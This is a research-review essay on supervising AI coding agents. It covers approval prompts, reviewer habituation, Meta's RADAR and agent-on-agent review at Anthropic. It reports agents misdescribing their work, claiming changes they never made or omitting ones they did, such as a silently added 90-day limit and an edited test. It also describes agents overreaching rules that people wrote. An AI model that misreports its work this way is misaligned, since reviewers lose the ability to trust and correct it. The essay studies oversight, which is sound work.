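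### Fewer, better-placed interruptions

Developers appear to want this kind of supervision. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of their participants wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

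People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Part of the difference must come from the question, since a plan invites revision more than a request to list some files does. Still, users who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them. One question about unpaid invoices at the planning stage would probably improve the pause feature more than 50 requests to run commands.

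Letting developers write their own rules about when an agent must ask for approval may not be enough to prevent overreach. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

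Shukla and colleagues' prototype, also called Hedwig, tries to learn when to ask. The developer can set hard limits, such as a folder that the agent must never change, and the program enforces these whatever the model proposes. For everything else, it describes each proposed action by 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused something similar. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts this to a score between 0 and 1:

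score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead but appears in a summary, and one below 0.20 stops the agent until the developer decides. For example, a total of 3 gives a score of 0.95, but if earlier refusals pull the total down to −2, the score is 0.12 and Hedwig asks the developer. Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly after each decision, so approvals in one part of the code make later questions there less likely. The developer can also withdraw trust from a single area without resetting the rest.

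Shukla and colleagues tried this on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. For the cautious developer, a judging model labeled four of the changes as needing approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test ran each condition once and had no real users, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it improves supervision.

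The design also depends on what an approval means. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that tools should not treat them as a settled preference. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and then stops requesting approval for low-risk plans. If real users approved its requests as readily as Claude Code users approve permission prompts, a typical user would reach that threshold without having read much, and would lose some of the plan reviews that people seem to take most seriously. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews each change, which might help it distinguish trust from fatigue, but Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested this with real developers.

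## How reviewers' scrutiny changes with experience

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after 50 or more prompts than near the start of a session. The same problem may develop more slowly in code review. Habituation is a decline in attention after many uneventful repetitions of the same check. A developer who has reviewed dozens of changes by agents and found little wrong may start to read them less carefully, which would raise her approval rate. But her approval rate would also rise if she had learned, correctly, that the agents' work is usually good.

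Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The data run from January to July 2025. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together, they wrote 11,429 reviews. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment, and one pull request can receive several reviews.

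### How 400 reviewers changed

Yu and colleagues compared early and late reviews by splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half. They also divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths (deciles) and pooled each decile across reviewers.

| Measure | Early | Late | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and tenth deciles |
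| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and tenth deciles |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and tenth deciles |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and tenth deciles |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

The approval rate rose by 6.7 points between the first and second halves of each person's reviews and by 14.5 points between the first and last deciles, but both figures describe the same gradual rise. The gap between the halves is smaller because each half includes reviews from near the midpoint. If approval rose in equal steps from one decile to the next, the halves would differ by five steps and the end deciles by nine. In the published figures, the first five deciles average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, a gap of 7.4 points, which is close to the reported 6.7. The small remaining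 difference may arise because the two comparisons counted different people. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, gives almost identical decile figures based on only the 173 people with 20 or more reviews.

The rise is statistically solid but small. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. Half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so one extra approval could move a person's approval rate for the first or second half of their reviews by about 12 points. That noise works in both directions, so it doesn't explain why the reviewers who became more approving outnumbered those who became less approving by almost two to one.

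The evidence also comes mostly from one agent. Approval rose by 9.1 points among reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 12.3. The estimates were +3.8 points for Cognition's Devin, +1.8 for Codex and −1.4 for Cursor, but the confidence intervals for these three all include zero.

### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have had good evidence for trusting agents more, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or repeated good experiences may have made them look less closely. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

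The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because approvals tend to have fewer comments. A reviewer who wants something fixed has to say what it is. Suppose approvals never had a comment on a specific line, while all other reviews averaged 1.40 throughout the period. With 27.9% approvals, the overall average would be 1.01 comments, as in the first decile. With 42.4% approvals, it would be 0.81, almost as low as the 0.79 in the tenth. The fall in comments would then add almost no evidence beyond the rise in approvals. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments, which seems more realistic, the rise in approvals would still account for about two-thirds of the fall. Yu and colleagues don't report comments separately for approvals and other reviews, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the rise in approvals explains.

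The follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang weakens the case a little further. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the 10,104 comments examined stayed about the same length, at 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. The share containing a question, suggested code or a request for an action such as renaming something fell only from 73% to 71%. However, this analysis misses reviewers who skim a change and approve it without commenting.

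The longer waits fit a heavy workload better than reflexive approval. But they are measured from when the pull request opens, so they include both time in the queue and time spent reading, and nobody measured the reading time separately. If a backlog were wearing reviewers down, slower reviews should also have been more likely to end in approval, but the difference was not significant.

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January, 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for agents was about ten points higher than the rate for people, partly because the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have become more lenient overall. But the comparison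 is by calendar month, not by how many reviews each person had done, so it can't show that experience caused the change. Only 26 people had reviewed enough of agents' work in both periods to be compared individually. Developers may also have been giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones, which would raise the approval rate for agents relative to the rate for people even if every reviewer stayed equally careful.

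In a separate regression, experience accounts for the rise, and the date for very little of it. However, each person's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with only a couple of dozen reviews per person.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, which is the most serious gap in their study. Merge rates offer a rough substitute. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80%, while those of Codex and Copilot stayed flat. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' merge rates fluctuated without a steady trend. If reviewers had been responding to better code, the largest shift should have been among Devin's reviewers, but it was among Copilot's. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the agents improved,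 but merge rates depend partly on reviewers' own judgments, so they can't show whether those judgments were sound.

Reviewers who start out too suspicious can also be right to trust agents more over time, even if the agents don't improve. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. A reviewer who starts with less trust and finds few faults should approve more, and could reasonably spend less time on each change.

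Reviewers may also get better at using agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorted human review comments in AIDev by whether they judged the code or told an agent what to do next. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human work. A developer who learns to write clearer tasks needs to give fewer follow-up instructions, so a larger share of her reviews will be approvals. This might explain some of the fall in comments too.

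Data from a larger set of projects suggests that workload plays a role. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their original rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on those without. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the amount of code grew that much, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35%. AI must have written some of the code that showed no signs of its use, but the similar fall in both groups looks more like reviewers running out of time than reviewers becoming used to agents.

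In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the extra reviewing left them fatigued. One participant was reluctant to let a review agent run every day because so many pull requests already needed review.

Workload is therefore the best-supported explanation for why reviewers commented less, and some of their extra trust was probably justified. Habituation is still plausible, especially given how people respond to permission prompts, but the AIDev data can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

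### A trend in the opposite direction

While Yu and colleagues' experienced reviewers were approving more readily, projects as a whole were merging a smaller share of agents' work without human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 2,860 GitHub repositories in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

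The two findings are compatible because a project can require a person to look at every change while its busiest reviewer looks less carefully at each one. The study periods also overlap only from May to July 2025, so Yu and colleagues may have observed reviewers before many projects tightened their rules.

Agarwal and colleagues stress that a reasonable change of definition can reverse their results. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only human in the review was the developer who had started the agent. By comparison, the author was the only person in the thread in 21.5% of human pull requests. Independent review has become more common if the agent counts as the author, since its user is then an independent reviewer. But if the agent is a tool, the user is checking her own work, and independent review has declined sharply. The distinction matters for the pause feature because the developer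 who requested it already believes it does what she asked for, while a colleague would not start with that belief.

### Why agents' changes are hard to review

Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners had written to learn what reviewers find difficult, which measurements of approvals and comments don't explain. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, removed irrelevant ones, and used language models to label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100. The researchers then built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as untested. Some of the documents promote products, and others may be AI-written.

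Practitioners most often start with the volume of code, which they say takes reviewers' time and reduces their motivation. But the total can be large even when individual changes are not. In Pham and Ghaleb (2026), *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, the median agent pull request in AIDev changed 90 lines and the median human one 88, and the agents' changes touched slightly fewer files. Other studies disagree about whether agents' or humans' changes are larger. Complexity may matter more than who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

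Another common complaint is that agents write tidy, conventional code even when they have misunderstood the task. When a person writes clumsy code, the reviewer can often tell that the author was unsure. One practitioner in the sample wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". According to the theory, a reviewer who distrusts AI code on principle reads more closely and catches more mistakes, but takes longer. For example, to see the mistake in the function that gives customers a free month when their pause ends on a billing day, a reviewer would have to ask what happens on the last day.

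A reviewer can ask a human author why the code was written a certain way. An agent can explain its code on request, but it may be inventing a reason after the fact, and the person who submitted the change may not know the reason either. Practitioners say that reconstructing the intent slows them down and leaves them with nothing to judge the code against. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29.3% chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human code. For AI-written code, 55.2% counted working through critical cases themselves as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human code.

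Revisions add to the reviewing time, because a careful reviewer has to reread everything after each one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. The increase is modest, but each round can take a long time. At 300 lines an hour, the pause feature takes two hours to read once and six hours to read three times. Hardly anyone will do that, and a developer who rereads only the lines the agent says it changed is relying on the agent's description.

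### When the description doesn't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests against their diffs. They scored each one on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had really changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The total score was

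*s* = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

with each part between 0 and 1. A description that promised new tests when no test file had changed would lose points for file types, for example. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, fell below it.

The true figure is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The score had flagged only 55% of the mismatches they found, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If those rates held across the whole dataset, about 2.4% of pull requests would be mismatched, but they may not hold, because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

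Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. Reviewers seem to notice many of these problems, since they accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. They accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's seriously mismatched pull requests. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs, very short descriptions and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so many of these were probably unfinished drafts.

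An omission is harder to notice than an empty diff. The agent's summary of the pause feature was true, but it left out the 90-day limit and the edited test. The summary would probably pass under Gong and colleagues' score, because it is a reasonable length and fits the task. It would pass the quick checks too.

It is also unclear whether agents describe their work less accurately than people do. Gong and colleagues did not compare agents with people, and the studies that made this comparison disagree slightly. Pham and Ghaleb used a language model to measure similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Agents' messages for individual commits matched the code better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot, 2026) compared descriptions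 directly with diffs and found slightly higher similarity for agents. That analysis covered only merged pull requests, so it left out many drafts that reviewers had rejected.

A description can also resemble a diff without being accurate. For example, "billing skips paused accounts" and "billing charges paused accounts" would both resemble a diff about billing and pauses. Someone still has to check the description's claims against the code, and read the code it doesn't mention to find what it omits.

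### Rotation, streak audits and personal trends

Yu and colleagues suggest that teams rotate reviewers, audit long runs of approvals, and show reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, together with data on later defects. They did not test any of these ideas.

Rotating reviewers would stop one person from reviewing most of the agents' work, but it would also send more changes to people who don't know the code, and reviewers who know the code give deeper comments. Rotation may not refresh anyone's attention either. In a small sample of people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by a similar amount for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If people become habituated to agents in general, rotation only spreads the repeated reviews across more people. Rotation is easier to justify as a way to share knowledge and reviewing work.

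A personal trend display has the same weakness as the research, because a rising approval rate could mean better agents or less careful reading. Only the defect data would help a developer tell which, and without them she might request a few trivial changes to make her graph look better. Yu, Liu and Zhang propose detecting habituation from changes in the wording of a reviewer's comments, but their best program is not much use yet. When it had to judge whether five comments came from the later half of a person's reviews, it scored 0.74 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, only slightly more than the 0.71 scored by always answering "later".

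A streak audit is more practical, because a team can compute one from the review records it already has:

1. Export every human review of an agent's pull request, with the reviewer, time, outcome and number of lines changed.
2. Keep only each person's first review of each pull request. Otherwise, a change that went through three rounds of comments would count as several decisions, usually ending in an approval.
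3. Sort the reviews by person and time, and count consecutive approvals. Any other outcome ends the run.
4. Compare the long runs with what chance would produce.
5. Have a second person reread a sample of changes from any run that stands out.

The comparison with chance is essential because a careful reviewer of good code will also produce long runs. If each review has the same probability *p* of ending in approval, the expected number of runs of at least *k* approvals among *n* reviews is

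*p*^*k* × [1 + (*n* − *k*)(1 − *p*)]

since a run must begin either with the first review or just after a review that wasn't an approval. For a developer with 200 reviews, this gives:

| Approval rate | Runs of 10 or more | Runs of 20 or more | Runs of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | less than 0.01 | almost none |
| 80% | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

If the team approves 80% of agents' changes at first review, a run of 12 approvals is unremarkable, but a run of 34 is worth investigating. The team should use its overall approval rate or the reviewer's own early rate as the baseline, *p*, because long runs would look normal against the current rate of someone who now approves 99% of changes. Easy tasks also tend to arrive together, for example when an agent updates 40 packages in a row, so the team should check what a run contained before drawing conclusions about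 the reviewer.

Bodkin and colleagues give useful sample sizes for the rereading, although they calculated them for audits of whether researchers understand their own work. If 10% of the approved changes contain a serious problem, rereading 22 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 5% do, the same chance requires rereading 45. The second reader should also receive some changes from outside the run, without knowing which are which. If faults are equally common in both groups, the run probably reflects the quality of the work and not a lapse in attention.

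Changing how the review is structured might help more than any of these audits. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander (2026) worked with the toolmaker JetBrains and practising developers to design a workflow that starts with an overview of the change, then moves to individual files and then to short pieces of code, with risk ratings along the way. It is not yet clear whether reviewers who use it catch more faults.

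To check whether its reviewers are still paying attention, a team could borrow the method of Anthropic's permission experiment and occasionally plant a known fault in a pull request. This would directly test whether reviewers notice the fault, which approval rates and comment counts can't do. The team would need its reviewers' agreement beforehand and a reliable way to stop the change from merging if nobody caught it.

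## Deciding which changes a person must read

A team that can't read every change needs a way to decide which ones a person should read. Most of LeadDev's respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know which ones those are. Meta has published a detailed account of a system for this called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which looks for changes that are safe enough to merge without human review and sends the rest to reviewers.

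### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

RADAR first classifies each change by who or what wrote it. Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same edit across many files, such as renaming a function. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve the program once and RADAR accepts its changes without an AI review of each one. If the codemod uses a language model, its output varies, so RADAR examines every change.

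Other changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts that each cover one kind of task. It was merging about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues studied it. Changes that developers submit themselves count as human-written, even if an AI tool helped.

To qualify for RADAR, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in the running service) over the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes in that time. It must also have enough merged changes to make that record meaningful. Each runbook is limited to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its record. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. It also blocks any with words such as "test" in their names, so that no agent alters the testing infrastructure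 unsupervised.

RADAR then rules out merging changes to open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a US law on companies' financial reporting. It applies further exclusions to changes written by people, for example if a reviewer has already rejected them.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. The cutoff depends on the source:

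| Source of the change | Must rank among the safest | Language model reads each change |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No requirement | No |
| RACER runbook with a strong record | 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | 20% | Yes |
| Person | 5% | Yes |

These are defaults, and each part of Meta can set its own.

A language model then reads the change and sorts each part into categories. Safe categories include removing unused code, formatting, and adding tests. Logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risks, and a single risk sends the whole change to a person. The model must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 to approve a change.

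The usual automated checks must pass as well. An approved change from a bot then merges after a set period unless a person rejects it first. A developer whose own change passes can merge it straight away and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the developer's change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it at all.

### A dead-code removal and a payment change

Suppose a RACER runbook proposes deleting a function that once formatted fax receipts. The runbook has merged 400 changes in 60 days without an incident, qualifies for the 50% cutoff, and hasn't reached its daily cap. The function isn't in an excluded area. The change ranks at the 31st percentile of risk, so it passes the 50% cutoff but would have failed the 20% cutoff. The language model classifies the change as dead code removal, flags no risks, and gives a confidence score of 9. The tests pass, nobody objects during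 the delay, and the change merges without anyone reading it.

That is probably the right outcome. It could still be a mistake if, for example, another program looks up the function by a name stored in a database, which neither the model nor the tests would detect. Someone would then have to restore the function.

Suppose an agent changes how a company refunds customers who pause an annual subscription. Refunds affect the revenue the company reports, so SOX covers the code, and RADAR sends the change to a person no matter how low its risk score is. If nobody had labelled the code as financial, the score might still have stopped the change. The language model should also withhold approval from any update to business logic that needs human judgment.

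Labels apply to particular code, but a change elsewhere can affect that code. In one version of the pause feature, a support tool caused wrong bills because it didn't set the agent's new "paused" flag. A change to that tool could cost customers money without touching any billing files, so an exclusion for the billing code wouldn't cover it.

### RADAR's safety record

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, about 62%. It reviewed up to 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed had a third the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth the production incident rate.

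These figures don't show that machine review is as good as human review, because RADAR selects the safest changes. A rough calculation shows that selection alone can create a large difference in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (60/10), and the remaining 90% at 0.44 times the average (40/90). The flagged changes' rate is therefore about 13 times that of the rest, even if the same people review both groups in the same way. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and drops runbooks that cause incidents, so a factor of 50 is not very surprising.

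The rates may also make RADAR look better than it is, because Meta counted reverts and incidents as a share of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. Some of those probably merged later, after a person had approved them, and others may never have merged. The results would still be good in the extreme case that none of the 38% merged and the comparison group contained only merged changes. The revert rate per merged change would then be 54% of the rate for other changes, not 33%, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

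To compare the two kinds of review fairly, Meta would have to randomly assign human reviewers to some of the changes that RADAR considers safe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned nothing at random. Their closest evidence to a direct comparison is a footnote about experts who examined every incident. Its wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of the incidents.

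Meta also relaxed one risk cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety stayed stable and that RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, but they report neither the earlier approval rate nor a statistical test. The record does support the claim that Meta merged hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes with few failures that anyone noticed.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. Either way, the comparison is again between easy changes and all the others.

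### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

RADAR handles changes of low to medium complexity. The Claude Code team has gone further and uses machines to review most of its product work. Wang describes several layers of checks. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the bugs they confirm appear in order of severity. Another review checks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge, as do failed checks.

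A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. After approval, a merge queue runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest main code, in case two changes work separately but not together. New features start behind a flag, a switch that can turn them off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use them first, and customers receive them gradually.

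A person must always review changes to some files, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the team's process (paddo, 2026), says these files include billing, the auto-updater and the files that control automated checks. The last two make sense because the other safeguards depend on them. A faulty auto-updater could stop a repair from reaching customers, and a change to the checks could let later mistakes through.

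In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explains that people on the team originally reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team gradually stopped having people review some files in the outer layers of the product, once the automated reviewer seemed to be catching every problem there. Code owners, the people responsible for particular areas, still read every change to the core. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of tests for the automated reviewer, so that later versions catch the same bug.

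An automated reviewer that catches every known problem in some files may still miss many elsewhere. According to an Anthropic analysis cited in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong, so it rarely wastes their time, but that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

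A person remains responsible for each merged change, under a rule the team calls "You land it, you own it". The author and the engineer on call watch the change after release and decide whether to repair it or roll it back.

The team checks whether the process saves human time by tracking the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request and how long it waits for a person. It uses reverts and incidents as the safety limit, because a rise in them would mean that the work had only moved from review to repairs. Reverts have fallen, which suggests that this hasn't happened, but none of these measures covers shared understanding of the code, which Wang accepts is the other purpose of review.

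### Osmani, Houck and Laycock on reading code

Osmani once advised developers to review every line of generated code. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that the review need not involve careful reading. He believes how soon an industry can stop reading most of its code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. A company that can switch off a broken button in minutes can therefore leave much more code unread than one that makes pacemakers.

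One difficulty, he says, is that an agent may give different answers to the same request, so people can't certify it as they could older code generators, and trust has to come from the checks around it. RADAR makes the same distinction among codemods, approving deterministic ones once and examining every change from the others. Osmani co-wrote the Claude Code team's post and says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

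Houck, who works at DX, doesn't want people to read every change either. He praises RADAR for saving human attention for the changes that need it. But he objects to treating review only as a search for defects, because teams also used it to share knowledge and teach junior engineers. In research he draws on, developers wanted AI to flag risky changes and handle routine checks, but not to merge code or take final responsibility.

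Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed with Houck on a panel and then replied to his essay in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She shares his worry about lost understanding but thinks review comes too late to prevent it. She suggests that teams compare designs before building one, work in pairs to learn from each other, and turn important design rules into automated tests, such as one that fails if any code outside billing changes an invoice.

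She would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change to the architecture, a sensitive security boundary, an unfamiliar part of a critical system, or anything the team feels unsure about. She also rejects AI agents that imitate human reviewers, which she calls "automating the ceremony". Part of the Claude Code team's process fits that description, although the team has also moved much of its checking to before the pull request.

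The pause feature supports both Houck and Laycock. In a short design session, someone would probably have asked about unpaid invoices, and someone might have pointed out that billing already had a general notion of account status. The team would then have needed 40 lines instead of 600, and no later review could have saved as much. But the agent added the 90-day limit while working, so nobody would have discussed it in the session, and someone had to read the diff to find it.

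A one-hour design session with three people takes three person-hours, more than the two hours one person needs to read the feature, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a bad design or makes the change much smaller. Laycock argues from experience that earlier collaboration would work better than review, and most of Houck's evidence about what review achieves predates agents.

All three want people to read the riskiest changes. They would probably also agree about the fax function, since a reviewer would learn almost nothing from its removal. Their disagreement matters most for ordinary features like account pausing. These features can do real damage, and a team learns its own product through them, but they are too common for everyone to discuss each one.

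### When agents review other agents

Adding more reviewing agents helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If five agents missed it independently, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, five are no better than one. Voting on reported bugs can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that no agent reported.

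Every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, and paddo argues that the process should include another company's model. In an experiment that replayed real changes, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Other models also had failures, and on one change every model failed.

In daily work, paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Over about five weeks, the second model found at least one real bug in 45 of 51 reviews and a serious one in 29. In one case, the code counted a refund twice after the payment company's system timed out. About a quarter of the findings were wrong.

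These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request produced 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, developers changed some of the code between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were genuine. There is also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The repeated failures in the replay tests are better evidence that a different model helps, but they come from only a few changes.

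An agent told to look for faults can also make code worse if it keeps finding more to fix. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. paddo had no such limit, and each round of review on one pull request found more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

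Repeated rounds of review could lead to over-engineering. A reviewer might ask what happens if a customer starts two pauses at once, and the coding agent adds a lock. In the next round, the reviewer asks what happens if the lock fails, so the agent adds a retry, and then a log of retries. Each objection is reasonable, but the team ends up with far more code to protect against something a customer may never do. Besides limiting the rounds, a team could require every finding to include a realistic case in which the new code fails, and let the author answer that the case isn't worth handling.

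Having so many reviewers can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. If the author assumes the agents have checked the change, and the approver assumes the author has, nobody may have checked the part that matters. A team with several reviewing agents can guard against this by giving each agent a specific job, such as checking permissions or looking for lost data, and naming one person to handle anything the agents leave unresolved.

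### A sorting procedure for a small team

A small team has no risk model trained on years of incidents, and its own record can't tell it much. Suppose an agent makes 15 changes of some kind in 60 days and none of them causes a problem. If the true failure rate were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance of such a clean record. With *n* clean changes, the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, by the same standard, is

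1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which gives 4.9% for 60 changes and 1% for 300. Meta's busiest runbooks can produce 300 changes in a morning, but a small team might need years.

It is easier to estimate how much a failure would cost. Reading a change is worthwhile, as far as faults are concerned, if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that it contains a fault the automated checks missed, *c* is the chance that a reader would notice, *L* is the cost of the failure, and *r* is the cost of reading. For the fax function, invented but plausible values are 0.5%, 30% and $500. Reading it would save 75 cents on average and cost $7.50 for five minutes of a developer's time. For a payment change with values of 5%, 30% and $20,000, reading would save $300 and cost $180 for two hours. The guesses for *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the cost of failure differs by a factor of 40, and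 the team knows roughly what it is. So a small team should sort mainly by consequences:

1. List the code where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. This usually includes payments, logins and permissions, personal data, and anything that deletes or converts stored data. Add the code these depend on, such as the account status that billing reads.
2. Add the files that control the review itself: existing tests, the settings for automated checks, the agents' instructions, and the sorting rules.
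3. Name a person who must approve changes to each of these areas, and enforce it in the repository's settings. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends domain experts for security-sensitive code.
4. Write a short list of routine changes that can merge unread if they pass the checks and an AI review, such as formatting, comments and small removals of dead code. Judge them by the files and lines in the diff, since the agent's description may be wrong.
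5. Have one person read everything else, preferably not the person who gave the agent the task.
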